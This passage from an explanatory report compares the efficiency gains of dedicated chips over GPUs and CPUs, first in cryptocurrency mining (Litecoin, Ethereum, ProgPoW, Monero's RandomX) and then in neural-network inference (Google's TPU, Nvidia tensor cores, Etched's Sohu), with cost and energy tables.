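| Bitcoin, SHA-256 | almost none | modeled in 2016 | 28 nm | 28 nm GPU | 820× |
| Litecoin, scrypt | 128 KB | modeled in 2016 | 28 nm | 28 nm GPU | 155× |
| Monero until 2019, CryptoNight | 2 MB | ASICs of 2018 | not stated | GPUs | about 50× (estimate) |
| Ethereum, Ethash | gigabytes | ASICs from 2018 | not stated | GPUs | about 2× (estimate) |
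| ProgPoW, proposed for Ethereum | gigabytes | hypothetical | – | GPUs | 1.1–1.2× (estimate) |
| Monero since 2019, RandomX | about 2 GB | Antminer X5, 2023 | not stated | AMD CPUs of the same generation | 0.5–1.2× |
| Monero since 2019, RandomX | about 2 GB | Antminer X9, 2026 | not stated | recent AMD CPUs | 1.3–4.2× |

The estimates come from *EIP-1057*, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal to replace the network's hash function. They are round numbers for efficiency in general, which *EIP-1057* says could mean speed, work per watt or work per dollar. Only the Bitcoin and Litecoin rows compare chips made on the same process.

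### Litecoin: a small memory on the chip

Litecoin's hash function, scrypt, reads and writes a 128 KB memory, one access after another. Magaki and colleagues designed a scrypt circuit and ran it through the same server model as their Bitcoin circuit. The Litecoin server with the lowest total cost uses 2.92 joules per million hashes, while AMD's 7970 GPU uses 452.

A Litecoin hash takes about 1,100 times as much energy as a Bitcoin hash on the GPU, but about 5,700 times as much on the ASIC. Unlike the Bitcoin ASIC, the GPU already had memory and the circuits to manage it, so adding memory accesses to the algorithm reduced the ASIC's efficiency far more than the GPU's.

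Memory also makes it harder to save energy by lowering the voltage. Magaki and colleagues assumed that the memory needs at least 0.9 volts. The logic can run at less, but each copy of the circuit takes up more silicon, so running many slow copies is expensive. The cheapest Litecoin server to own runs its logic at 0.70 volts, while the cheapest Bitcoin server runs at 0.49. At 0.47 volts, the Litecoin ASIC's energy advantage over the GPU would rise from 155 to 225, but the server would cost more than three times as much for the same speed. By this comparison, the higher voltage accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in the drop from 820 to 155, and the memory itself for the other 3.6.

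The published advantage in total cost of ownership is also 155, compared with 1,057 for Bitcoin. If the costs cover equal periods, both figures halve, to about 78 and 529.

GPUs could not compete against even a 78-fold advantage. Litecoin's network computed about 1.45 million MH/s at the time of the study. To reach that speed, miners would have needed 2.3 million of the AMD GPUs, drawing some 650 megawatts, more than the experts' estimate for all of Bitcoin's ASICs. Dedicated chips must already have been doing most of the mining. Magaki and colleagues calculate that 1,248 of their servers could have replaced the entire network.

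*EIP-1057* estimates the possible gain for scrypt at about 1,000-fold, the same as for Bitcoin, because scrypt's 128 KB of memory fits easily on a chip next to the arithmetic circuits. The lower figure from Magaki and colleagues is more credible because they laid out the circuit and included the memory's energy and area. By both estimates, 128 KB was too little to keep ASICs out.

### Ethereum: a memory too large for the chip

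Ethereum's designers wanted people to be able to mine on ordinary hardware at roughly equal cost. Their hash function, Ethash, uses a dataset of several gigabytes, which has to be stored in separate memory chips. For each hash, the miner reads 64 entries of 128 bytes from unpredictable places in the dataset, or 8 KB in total, and does very little arithmetic on them.

Memory bandwidth therefore limits mining speed. At 732 gigabytes per second, for example, a P100 GPU can compute at most about 89 million Ethash hashes per second. An ASIC with the same memory chips would have the same limit. Its designers could save energy by leaving out most of the GPU's other circuits, but the ASIC would still use energy to read the data. *EIP-1057* estimates the remaining gain at about twofold.

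Nvidia's mining product was close to an ordinary GPU. *Nvidia CMP 170HX cryptomining flagship listed at US$4,500* (Tyson, 2021) describes a 250-watt card with 4,480 general-purpose cores and 8 GB of fast memory.

Ethash did not keep ASICs out entirely. Bitmain released the Antminer E3 in 2018, and *EIP-1057* describes it as more efficient than GPUs. In a passage that seems to date from about 2020, *EIP-1057* says ASICs may have provided as much as 40% of Ethereum's computing power. That would still have left most of the network to GPUs two years after the E3 appeared. In Bitcoin, by contrast, ASICs with about a 50-fold advantage made GPUs unprofitable soon after their release. The slow spread of ASICs on Ethereum is consistent with about a twofold advantage but doesn't confirm that figure, and later ASICs may have had a larger lead than the first.

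### ProgPoW: an algorithm shaped like a GPU

In May 2018 a semi-anonymous group called IfDefElse proposed ProgPoW ("programmatic proof of work") as a replacement for Ethash. According to Jameson (2020), who worked at the Ethereum Foundation but wrote in a personal capacity, the group wanted to make ASICs too expensive to be worth building, but did not expect to make them impossible.

Ethash uses a GPU's memory but leaves most of its other circuits idle, and an ASIC saves energy by removing the idle circuits. IfDefElse designed ProgPoW to use those circuits. It doubles the size of each memory read to 256 bytes and adds random arithmetic and reads from a small, fast cache. Each hash has 64 rounds, and in each round 16 parallel lanes perform 18 random arithmetic operations each, for a total of about 18,000 operations per hash. These are 32-bit operations that GPUs support, such as addition,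 multiplication and rotation.

The sequence of operations changes every ten blocks, or about every two minutes. The computer's CPU writes a new program each time and compiles it for the GPU. A chip with one fixed sequence would be useless within minutes, so an ASIC would have to be programmable too. IfDefElse chose a short interval because some miners could write faster versions of the program by hand if it lasted about five days.

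An ASIC designer could still remove a GPU's graphics circuits and floating-point units and tailor a few instructions to ProgPoW. IfDefElse, the team that designed ProgPoW, estimates in *EIP-1057* that this would make the ASIC only 1.1 to 1.2 times as efficient as a GPU. CryptoSlate reports a higher limit from the same team, 1.5 times. The team had openly worked with Nvidia and AMD, whose GPUs would benefit from ProgPoW.

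Critics doubted that the gap would stay so small. In the forum thread *ProgPoW Audit Delay Issue*, one participant predicted that ASICs could reach the network four to six months after Ethereum committed to the change, because manufacturers had had time to study the design. The participant also thought GPU mining would not survive even a twofold gap. The concern is reasonable because competition among miners pushes revenue toward the costs of the most efficient machines. A gap of 1.2 would matter much less, because a GPU owner whose electricity is 20% cheaper could make up for most of it.

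A new algorithm can also have new flaws. Participants in another thread, *EIP-ProgPoW*, discuss an exploit that would have let miners speed up their work. The developers fixed it before anyone adopted the algorithm.

Ethereum never adopted ProgPoW. *ECIP 1070* (Khoury, 2019) proposed a version for Ethereum Classic, a smaller network that had split from Ethereum, but Ethereum Classic's developers rejected the proposal. In September 2022 Ethereum stopped using mining and began choosing who adds blocks based on the coins they deposit. GPU owners could sell their GPUs to gamers or use them for other computing, while owners of Ethash ASICs could only switch to much smaller coins that used a compatible function.

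Some newer mining algorithms also suit GPUs. Miners of the coin Pearl multiply random matrices, which GPUs' matrix units are designed to do. Uko (2026), in *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts*, reports an estimate that Pearl's network had the computing power of 320,000 gaming GPUs. An ASIC for Pearl would have to outperform hardware that chipmakers already optimize for AI, so its gain over GPUs should be far smaller than that of Bitcoin ASICs.

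### Monero: changing the rules

Monero, a currency designed for private payments, originally used a hash function called CryptoNight, which needs 2 MB of memory for each hash and does less arithmetic than scrypt. According to *EIP-1057*, memory would take up almost all of a CryptoNight ASIC, which limits the number of hashing circuits that fit on it. The estimated efficiency gain from using an ASIC is still about 50-fold.

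The gain depends on more than the amount of memory. Equihash, another memory-heavy function, needs about 150 MB, 75 times as much as CryptoNight, but *EIP-1057* estimates a larger gain for it, about 100-fold. Equihash mainly sorts and compares strings of bits, which a dedicated circuit can do extremely fast. Ethash allows a much smaller gain because its data doesn't fit on the chip and it does almost nothing with the data except read it.

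Monero's developers relied on more than memory to resist ASICs. In February 2018, dEBRYUNE and dnaleor (2018) announced in *PoW change and key reuse* that the project would respond quickly to any ASIC and consider changing the hash function slightly at every hard fork. A hard fork is a change to a network's rules that older software cannot follow.

The next month, the manufacturer Baikal announced an ASIC, and in the same week Bitmain announced the Antminer X3, which had ten times the computing power of Baikal's machine, CriptoNoticias reports. The X3 computed 220,000 hashes per second on 455 watts. Riccardo Spagni, then Monero's lead developer, criticized Bitmain for selling a machine that would be unable to mine the coin after the next fork.

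After Monero changed its mining function in April, the network's hashrate, its total mining speed, "dropped dramatically", according to TweakTown's *Monero hard fork successful, miners rejoice*. The change was small and ordinary miners only had to update their software, so the drop suggests that ASICs had been doing much of the mining. Bitmain had announced the X3 only weeks earlier, so many of those ASICs had probably been running privately before customers could buy them.

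Monero already upgraded its rules every six months, as Monero Project (2020) describes, and from April 2018 to March 2019 it used these upgrades to keep changing its hash function. The developers of another coin, Grin, planned the same schedule. But according to CoinDesk's *Grin Is Hard Forking Every Six Months*, they wanted it only until the ASIC market became more competitive, and thought permanent forking would be dangerous. Somebody has to decide on each change, and every miner and exchange has to install it.

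Small changes to an algorithm also fail against chips that can adapt to them. The function X11 runs 11 different hash functions in a fixed order, and related functions use other orders. Baikal's BK-X, an ASIC described in *EIP-1057*, has a separate circuit for each of several hash functions and a programmable controller that sets their order. Its maker could update it for new algorithms that rearranged the same functions. The designers hardwired only the parts that stayed the same, which kept most of the efficiency of an ASIC without tying the chip to one algorithm.

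### RandomX: random programs for CPUs

In late 2019 Monero replaced CryptoNight with RandomX, which was meant to last. Its developers designed it for CPUs because more people own CPUs than GPUs, according to its design document.

Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019) explains how the function works. The miner first builds a large dataset in memory and fills a smaller working area that fits in a CPU's cache. It then generates and runs a random program. The program uses CPU features that would take up extra area on an ASIC, including high-precision floating-point arithmetic, branches and out-of-order execution. Each hash takes eight programs in a row, and the result of each program determines the next. A miner can't tell in advance whether all eight will be easy, so a designer can't build a simpler chip that handles only easy programs.

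In *RandomX v2 testing*, SChernykh counts about 4.2 million instructions per RandomX hash, whereas a Bitcoin hash takes a few thousand operations. RandomX's instructions change with every hash, so designers can't replace them with fixed wiring as they do for Bitcoin, and a RandomX machine needs something very much like a CPU.

Monero's hashrate rose from 309 to 952 million hashes per second within a week of the switch from CryptoNight to RandomX, according to FXStreet's *Monero (XMR) hash rate jumped by nearly 200% in seven days* (2019). The increase is a poor measure of how much hardware joined or left, because the two algorithms require different amounts of work per hash.

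Bitmain began selling a RandomX machine, the Antminer X5, in September 2023. It computes 212,000 hashes per second on 1,350 watts, or 157 hashes per joule. Spagni said it was a board with several CPUs based on RISC-V, a free instruction set, rather than an ASIC. A Monero contributor judged it no more efficient than a computer with AMD's Ryzen chips. SChernykh's tests support this judgment, since two AMD CPUs from the generation then on sale reached 131 and 318 hashes per joule. The contributor also suspected that Bitmain had been mining with the hardware since about 2021.

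The Antminer X9 is considerably better. Bitmain rates it at one million hashes per second at 2,472 watts, or 405 hashes per joule, and planned to ship it from July 2026. Its lead over a CPU depends heavily on which CPU miners use and how fast they run it.

| CPU and power setting | Hashes per joule | X9's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ryzen 9 9950X at 285 W | 95 | 4.2× |
| Ryzen 9 9950X at 100 W | 199 | 2.0× |
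| Ryzen AI 9 365 at 28 W | 276 | 1.5× |
| Ryzen 9 7945HX at 62 W | 318 | 1.3× |

The CPU power figures leave out the rest of the computer, while the X9's figure covers the whole machine, so the X9's real lead is somewhat larger. One tester's computer drew 140 watts at the wall when its CPU was using roughly 88, though the 140 watts included a graphics card that a mining computer wouldn't need.

The X9 has a larger advantage in purchase price. It costs $5,600 and mines as fast as about 37 Ryzen 9 9950X chips running at full power. That comes to about $150 per chip replaced, a fraction of the CPU's price, and the CPUs would also need motherboards and memory. RandomX has kept the energy gain small, but a manufacturer can still save money by leaving out hardware that mining doesn't use.

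Monero's developers responded by releasing a second version of RandomX in March 2026, according to CoinPro's *Monero Under Pressure*. Its programs are 50% longer, and it requests data from memory earlier, so CPUs probably spend less time waiting. Each hash takes 53% more work, but the 9950X at full power computes almost as many hashes per second as before. If the X9 can't do more work per joule than it did on the first version, its advantage over the CPUs at the two ends of the table would fall from a factor of 1.3–4.2 to 1.0–2.8. Hugo Quinteiro, an analyst quoted by CoinPro, expects Bitmain to respond with new optimizations and the developers to have to keep changing the algorithm.

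Monero's hashrate showed little sign of a rush of new machines by the fall of 2026. It was 7.17 billion hashes per second on October 26, about 5% below its January peak, according to EconoTimes' *Monero Hashrate Reaches 7.17 GH/s, 4.9% Below January Peak* (2026). About 7,200 X9s could match that speed. Some X9s may have been running by then, but if so, they were either few or had replaced CPUs rather than adding to them.

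### A smaller gain or a shorter life

Memory-heavy functions discourage ASICs by reducing how much they save each year. Rule changes discourage them by ending that saving early, though they don't reduce its yearly amount. The owner then loses any part of the investment the chip has not yet earned back.

Suppose a company spends $20 million a year on a computation and could design an ASIC for $10 million. The table shows its total savings minus the design cost.

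| ASIC's cost advantage | Algorithm lasts six months | Algorithm lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | loses $5 million | saves $20 million |
| 50× | loses $0.2 million | saves $48.8 million |

A chip with a twofold advantage that lasts three years is a much better investment than one with a 50-fold advantage that lasts six months. A twofold advantage already saves half of the yearly bill, so a larger advantage can at most double the savings, while making the chip last six times as long multiplies them by six. The loss on a short-lived chip would also be larger than the table shows, because the company would have to write off the hardware before it wore out.

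The same applies to someone who buys a finished machine. ASIC Miner Value's *Antminer X9 (1Mh/s)* lists an estimated profit of about $27 a day after electricity. At that rate, an X9 would take about seven months to recover its price. If Monero still replaced its function every six months, a buyer would lose about $700, even though the X9 is more efficient than any of the CPUs in the tests. A CPU owner would only have to update the mining software, and could still use or sell the computer after giving up mining.

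## How much can a dedicated chip gain over a GPU on neural networks?

Google's first AI chip, deployed in 2015, did 25 to 29 times as much work per watt as a GPU of the time. GPU makers have since adopted its main advantages, low-precision arithmetic and circuits that multiply whole matrices. By Nvidia's figures, instruction overhead now takes about 20% of the energy of a matrix operation, so removing all of it would make a chip only 1.25 times as efficient. When arithmetic limits the speed, running the chip at a lower voltage could raise the gain to several-fold. When a language model serves only a few users, memory limits the speed instead, and a dedicated chip with the same memory gains almost nothing.

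### A forecast from 2016

Besides ASIC servers for mining and video, Magaki and colleagues modeled one for convolutional neural networks, which are used mainly to recognize images. They compared it with Nvidia's K20X, a data-center GPU, and measured speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS).

| | K20X GPU | Modeled 28 nm ASIC server | ASIC's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.26 TOPS | 235 TOPS | – |
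| Power | 225 W | 1,811 W | – |
| Purchase cost | $3,300 | $2,538 | – |
| Assumed lifetime | 3 years | 1.5 years | – |
| Energy per trillion operations | 865 J | 7.7 J | 112× |
| Lifetime TCO per TOPS | $8,499 | $42.60 | 199× |

The ASIC is based on DaDianNao, a research design that keeps a network's weights in memory on the chip. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that DaDianNao's designers completed a layout but never had the chip made. The design calculates with 16-bit integers, while the K20X uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which take far more energy to process.

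The GPU's speed is the most doubtful number in the comparison. *Hardware for Deep Learning*, by Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2023), lists the K20X's peak as 3.94 TOPS, 15 times the speed in the table, and the table doesn't explain its lower figure. Real programs rarely reach a chip's peak, but if the GPU ran at even half its peak, the ASIC's energy advantage would drop from 112 times to about 15 times. At full peak, it would be 7.4 times.

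The cost accounting, by contrast, understates the chip's advantage. The GPU's TCO per TOPS is lower than its purchase cost of $12,692 per TOPS, so the TCO seems to leave out the price of the card, as in the Bitcoin comparison. Adding the card and comparing costs per year of work raises the advantage from 199 to about 250. Assuming the GPU ran at its peak speed would then lower it to about 16. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how fast the GPU really ran.

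### Google's first TPU

Google had already been using its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a neural-network ASIC, for about a year when that forecast appeared. Its engineers had designed and deployed the chip in 15 months, aiming for a tenfold improvement in cost-performance over GPUs. They compared it with Nvidia's K80, a GPU in the same data centers. Both chips used a 28 nm process, so newer transistors don't explain the difference in their results.

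The TPU is built around a grid of 256 by 256 units, each of which multiplies two 8-bit integers and adds the result to a running total. The chip loads a block of weights into the grid, then feeds in data from one side. Each value passes from unit to unit, so the chip reads it from the buffer once and uses it 256 times. One instruction can run the grid for thousands of clock cycles, and the control circuits take up only 2% of the chip.

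Jouppi and colleagues tested the chips on six networks that represented 95% of the neural-network work in Google's data centers, not counting training. They were of three types: multi-layer perceptrons, in which every value in one layer feeds every value in the next; LSTMs, which process sequences such as speech or text; and convolutional networks.

| Type of network | Share of TPU use | TPU's speed relative to one K80 chip |
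|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptrons | 61% | 16.7× and 60× |
| LSTMs | 29% | 8× and 1× |
| Convolutional networks | 5% | 25.4× and 26.3× |
| Average weighted by use | – | 15.3× |

The K80 GPU did badly partly because users were waiting for answers. One application had to answer 99% of requests within 7 milliseconds. To meet that limit, the K80 could process only 16 requests at a time, which held it to 37% of its top speed. The TPU could process 200 at a time and reached 80% of its own top speed.

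The TPU server did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as the K80 GPU server when the power of the whole server was counted. The advantage rose to 25 to 29 times when the host computer's power was excluded, and Google used this figure to justify building the chip. The company kept its prices secret, so the researchers used work per watt as a stand-in for work per dollar. Their abstract gives a higher range, 30 to 80 times, because it also covers a comparison with a CPU.

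Much of the gain came from the number format. The TPU had 25 times as many multiply-add units as the K80, and they were small because they worked on 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. By Dally's figures, multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2 pJ, compared with 3.7 pJ for two 32-bit floating-point numbers.

Other chips can use 8-bit numbers too. When Google's engineers rewrote one network to use them on a CPU, it ran about 3.5 times as fast. If every network had improved that much, the TPU's advantage over the CPU in work per watt would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

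Nvidia soon added fast 8-bit arithmetic to its GPUs. Its P40, released in 2016, was rated at 47 TOPS and 250 watts. In a single new GPU generation, the TPU's lead in rated peak speed per rated watt fell from 66 times over the K80 to 6.5 times over the P40. The P40 had the advantage of a 16 nm process, so the TPU's lead would have been larger at equal process.

Memory bandwidth also limited the TPU. It could read 34 gigabytes per second from its weight memory, against the K80's 160, and this limited its speed on four of the six networks. On one of the LSTMs, the TPU reached only 2.8 of its 92 TOPS and was no faster than the GPU. In the researchers' model, quadrupling the clock speed hardly helped these four networks, while quadrupling the memory bandwidth made the average network three times as fast. They estimated that with the K80's type of memory, the TPU's lead in work per watt would have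 grown from 25–29 times to 42–68 times.

### How GPUs gained matrix units

In 2017 Nvidia began building matrix units, which it calls tensor cores, into its data-center GPUs. As with the custom video units in Hameed and colleagues' experiment, one instruction starts many small operations on data that is already in place. An ordinary GPU instruction multiplies one pair of numbers in each parallel lane and adds the result to a third, whereas a tensor core instruction multiplies two small matrices and adds a third, as Modal's *What is a Tensor Core?* explains. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices, for example, takes 64 multiply-adds but only 32 input numbers, because the unit uses each number four times.

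The table compares Dally's estimate of a GPU's overhead, 30 pJ per instruction, with the energy that four kinds of instruction use for arithmetic. The energies are for a 45 nm process, but the proportions matter more than the absolute values.

| Instruction | Energy of the arithmetic | Overhead as a share of the total | Most an ASIC could gain by removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 pJ | 95% | 21× |
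| Four multiply-adds | 6 pJ | 83% | 6× |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 pJ | 21% | 1.27× |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | 160 pJ | 16% | 1.19× |

Dally's own table lists the overheads as 2,000%, 500%, 22% and 16%. The first two are percentages of the arithmetic alone, while the last two seem to be shares of the total, so the table above uses shares of the total throughout.

Matrix units were one of several changes that made GPUs much faster at neural networks. Peak speed rose from 3.94 TOPS on the K20X in 2012 to 4,000 TOPS on the H100 about ten years later. Dally attributes a factor of 16 in this thousandfold gain to smaller number formats, 12.5 to instructions that do more work, 2.5 to better manufacturing, and 2 to skipping zeros. The last factor applies only to networks whose developers have set half the weights to zero in a regular pattern.

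After the first chips, Bitcoin ASICs improved mostly through better manufacturing. But GPUs started out poorly suited to neural networks, so Nvidia had far more to gain from changing the design. Many of its changes were ones an ASIC designer would also have made.

GPUs have also overtaken the ASIC that Magaki and colleagues modeled in energy efficiency. An H100 running 16-bit arithmetic without skipping zeros is rated at 1,000 trillion operations per second and 700 watts, which works out to 0.7 joules per trillion operations. That is one-eleventh of what the modeled server uses, although the H100 has much newer transistors and the comparison uses its peak speed.

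By 2025 Google's and Nvidia's chips had almost the same rated speed. Google rates its Ironwood TPU at 4,614 trillion 8-bit floating-point operations per second, and Nvidia rates its B200 GPU at about 4,500 without skipping zeros. Their memory bandwidths are also similar, at about 7.4 and 8 terabytes per second. In 2015 the first TPU's peak speed was 33 times that of an Nvidia K80 chip, though the two figures used different number formats. The 2025 ratings don't cover power or price, so the TPU could still have an advantage in either.

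### The most an ASIC can gain from removing overhead

If a dedicated chip can avoid a share *f* of the energy a GPU uses, and everything else stays the same, it uses 1 − *f* as much energy. Its greatest possible gain is therefore:

gain = 1/(1 − *f*)

If overhead accounts for 20% of a GPU's energy use, a dedicated chip that eliminated it would be 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as efficient. A tenfold gain would require the GPU to waste 90% of its energy. In Bitcoin mining, the ASIC's 820-fold gain means it avoids 99.9% of the energy a GPU uses.

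The limit is somewhat higher for a whole neural network, because GPUs don't do all the work in their matrix units. They use their ordinary cores for the steps between a language model's matrix multiplications, such as scaling numbers and turning scores into percentages. Suppose these steps take 15% of the energy, with 95% of that being overhead, as for a single multiply-add, and matrix instructions take the other 85%, with 20% overhead. An ASIC could then avoid 31% of the total energy, for a gain of 1.45.

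The formula leaves out improvements to the arithmetic itself. A designer might choose a smaller number format, lower the voltage, or reuse data more often so the chip reads less from memory. These changes can save more than removing instructions does, but GPU designers can make them too.

Dally reports that a small Nvidia test chip performed 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 9 trillion for the H100. The 5 nm chip is an accelerator for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Not all of the tenfold gap comes from specialization, because the test chip used 4-bit numbers, while the H100's figure is for 8-bit numbers. The test chip also ran at only 0.46 volts, and half of its inputs were zeros.

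As in mining, the low voltage also slows the chip, so it needs more silicon to do the same work in the same time. At its lowest clock speed, 152 MHz, the chip's 1,024 multiply-add units perform about 0.31 trillion operations per second on 0.153 mm² of silicon. Matching the H100's 2,000 trillion operations per second, not counting skipped zeros, would take about 6,400 copies totaling 980 mm², excluding connections to memory and to other chips.

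### When memory sets the speed

Suppose a language model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, and a chip's memory delivers 8 terabytes per second. Generating each token requires reading all the weights, which takes 8.75 milliseconds, so the chip can generate at most 114 tokens per second for a single user. A GPU and an ASIC with that memory have the same limit, however fast their arithmetic.

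An ASIC would save hardly any energy either. Dally's figure for reading four bytes from a separate memory chip is 640 pJ, so each one-byte weight takes 160 pJ to read. Multiplying it and adding the result takes about 0.3 pJ. Even if a GPU's instructions added 20% to the energy of the arithmetic, removing them would save less than a thousandth of the total.

Serving 100 users together yields 100 tokens in the same 8.75 milliseconds. Adding users raises the total output until the chip reaches its arithmetic limit. Each token needs about 140 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for every weight, so a chip that performs 4,500 trillion operations per second can produce at most about 32,100 tokens per second. It reaches this limit at 281 users.

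The table compares such a GPU with a hypothetical ASIC that has the same memory but four times the arithmetic speed.

| Users served together | GPU, total tokens per second | ASIC, total tokens per second | ASIC's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 | 114 | none |
| 100 | 11,400 | 11,400 | none |
| 281 | 32,100 | 32,100 | none |
| 1,000 | 32,100 | 114,000 | 3.6× |
| 2,000 | 32,100 | 129,000 | 4× |

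With 1,000 users, each GPU user gets 32 tokens per second, while each ASIC user gets 114. A service that wants quick replies might limit its GPU to 281 users, so the ASIC could be worth more to it than one would expect from the totals.

The table also overstates the ASIC's advantage because it leaves out the KV cache, the stored data about earlier text that the chip has to read to continue a conversation. Each user has a separate cache, so serving more users doesn't reduce the amount of cache data read per token. If each cache takes up one gigabyte, a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second allows at most 8,000 tokens per second in total, even if reading the weights took no time. This is a quarter of what the GPU's arithmetic would allow, so the ASIC's extra arithmetic wouldn't produce any more tokens.

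Faster arithmetic helps more when a model processes a prompt than when it generates an answer. All the prompt's tokens are known in advance, so the chip can process many of them each time it reads the weights. A service whose users submit long documents and want short answers could therefore benefit from an ASIC far more than one whose users ask short questions and want long answers.

Designers can also get around the limit by reading from several chips' memory at once. If eight chips each hold an eighth of the model, they can read it eight times as fast as one chip, which would allow up to 914 tokens per second for one user. The actual speed is lower because the chips must exchange results after each step. GPU servers already split models this way.

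Another option is to keep the weights in fast memory on the chips, as DaDianNao was designed to do. But each DaDianNao chip holds only 36 mebibytes of weights, so a 70-gigabyte model would need more than 1,800 of them.

### The case for an order-of-magnitude gain

The startup Etched has made the best-known bet on chips for transformers. When it announced its Sohu chip in June 2024, it claimed that a server with eight Sohus would process 500,000 tokens per second on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Etched said the server would replace 160 H100s, a 20-fold gain per chip. According to the overhead table, an ASIC could use about 20 times less energy than a GPU without matrix units.

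Etched's claim, however, was about speed per chip, and it depended on a slow baseline. It implies that each H100 processed about 3,100 tokens per second, while the chip's rated arithmetic speed of 2,000 TOPS for 8-bit numbers would allow about 14,300. A factor of 4.6 in the claimed gain therefore came from GPUs running below their peak, and the remaining factor of 4.4 came from Sohu being faster than that peak. GPU owners can recover some of the first factor with better software.

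A dedicated chip could still have a real speed advantage over a GPU. A GPU needs circuits for graphics, scientific computing and ordinary programs, and a designer who leaves these out can fit more matrix units in the same area of silicon. Power then becomes the main obstacle, because the extra units would overheat at normal voltage.

In *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026), Etched says that other AI chips slow down when they get too hot and often stay below half of their peak speed. It says it has solved this problem by running its chip's arithmetic circuits at less than half the voltage used in most AI chips. Etched claims that its chip can run very large models at more than 80% of its peak speed.

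If a GPU spent all its energy on matrix instructions, and 20% of that energy was overhead, an ASIC that removed the overhead and cut the remaining energy fourfold by halving the voltage would be five times as efficient. If half of the GPU's energy went to memory and communication instead, and the ASIC didn't reduce that half, the gain would be only 1.7 times. Etched attributes the higher share of peak speed largely to using less power, so it can't simply be multiplied by these gains.

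A tenfold gain in efficiency would therefore need further savings, such as a smaller number format than the GPU uses or far fewer memory accesses. Etched is also working on combining fast memory on its chips with larger separate memory chips, and on linking the chips so that each can quickly read data held by the others. This could make replies much faster for individual users, but the benefit comes from more memory bandwidth, not from a circuit that only runs transformers.

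Etched started out designing chips for specific AI models and later switched to supporting a variety of designs, according to *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Converge Digest reports that Etched's systems run the transformers DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, and also Mamba, which is not a transformer. The improvements Etched now advertises would help any model that consists mostly of matrix multiplications.

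Outsiders can't yet check how large those improvements are. Etched had working chips from TSMC by early 2026 and reported more than $1 billion in customer contracts that June, but it had released no third-party benchmark results, as eWEEK's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* (2026) noted. It shipped its first rack in July to the trading firm Jane Street. In its August announcement, Etched (2026) quoted Jane Street as being "pleased with the early results". However, Jane Street has a financial interest in Etched's success because it also led the $700 million investment announced that day, which valued Etched at $21 billion.

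### The case that GPUs have already taken most of the gain

Dally's figures support the view that a dedicated chip gains little over a GPU on neural networks. Once matrix instructions have cut the overhead to about a fifth of the energy used, removing the rest gains little and leaves a chip that can't run other programs. The remaining energy goes to arithmetic and data movement, which an ASIC also needs.

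GPU makers can also copy a dedicated circuit if enough customers need it. Dally's list of specialized units already inside GPUs includes circuits for drawing triangles, filtering textures, compressing data, tracing rays of light and multiplying matrices. Dally also describes a specialized unit for comparing gene sequences that used 26,000 times less energy than a CPU. The H100 GPU has instructions for dynamic programming, the method that unit uses to compare sequences.

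Nvidia uses its experimental accelerators to test ideas for future GPUs. If a 4-bit format or a low-voltage circuit works well in a test chip, the company can add it to its GPUs, which already have customers and software. An ASIC maker's advantage from such an idea may therefore last only a generation or two.

This argument is strongest for instruction overhead, where Dally gives numbers, and weaker for the rest of the chip. The 20% figure covers only the energy of a matrix instruction, not the cost of silicon that a neural network never uses or the time that matrix units spend waiting for data. The estimates also come from Nvidia, which sells GPUs, and use energies for a 45 nm process. On newer processes, moving data may take more energy relative to arithmetic, so a chip that moves less data could gain more.

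For work limited by arithmetic, a gain of 1.25 to 1.5 times is therefore well supported, and a gain of about five times is possible if a chip can run at half the voltage without losing much speed. A GPU maker could match much of the larger gain by lowering the voltage of its own matrix units.

### Why a cheaper chip may not be a more efficient one

A company can save money by making its own chips even if they are no better than GPUs, because it no longer pays the GPU maker's profit. In a hypothetical example, a GPU costs $10,000 to make, sells for $40,000, and uses $10,000 of power and cooling over its lifetime. A dedicated chip is equally fast and costs the same to make, but is 1.25 times as energy-efficient.

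| Option | Purchase | Power and cooling | Total | Gain over the purchased GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU at the market price | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | – |
| Equivalent chip made at cost | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 2.5× |
| Dedicated chip at the market price | $40,000 | $8,000 | $48,000 | 1.04× |
| Dedicated chip made at cost | $10,000 | $8,000 | $18,000 | 2.8× |

Almost all of the 2.8-fold saving comes from the purchase price, so most of it would disappear if the GPU maker lowered its price. Specialization alone saves only 4%, because electricity is a small part of the total cost. The company also has to pay for designing the chip, so it needs to use many of them.

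The 2016 forecast compared the cost of building the ASIC server with the GPU's price, as the Bitcoin comparison had done, so it mixed the saving from specialization with the saving from avoiding the GPU supplier's profit. The first TPU's lead in work per watt doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on what either chip cost. Buying a dedicated chip doesn't necessarily avoid a supplier's profit, since a customer who buys a rack from Etched pays Etched's profit instead of Nvidia's.

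## Do AI models stay the same long enough for a fixed chip to pay?

A chip that runs transformers in general can stay useful for years, but a chip for one particular model will usually arrive too late. Neural networks have relied on matrix multiplication since before Google built its first AI chip, and transformers have been the standard design for language models since soon after 2017. But developers often change the layers inside a transformer within months, and a leading model loses half of its share of customers' spending in about 12 weeks. The cost of designing a chip is a smaller obstacle, because the largest AI companies spend enough to recover it within a year.

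### What has stayed the same

Google tested its first TPU on three types of neural network. None was a transformer, but all consisted mainly of matrix multiplications, as transformers do. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) reports how the mix of networks on Google's chips changed over the next six years.

| Type of network | July 2016 (inference) | April 2019 (both) | February 2020 (inference) | October 2022 (training) |
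|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptrons and recommendation models | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
| Recurrent networks, such as LSTMs | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
| Convolutional networks | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
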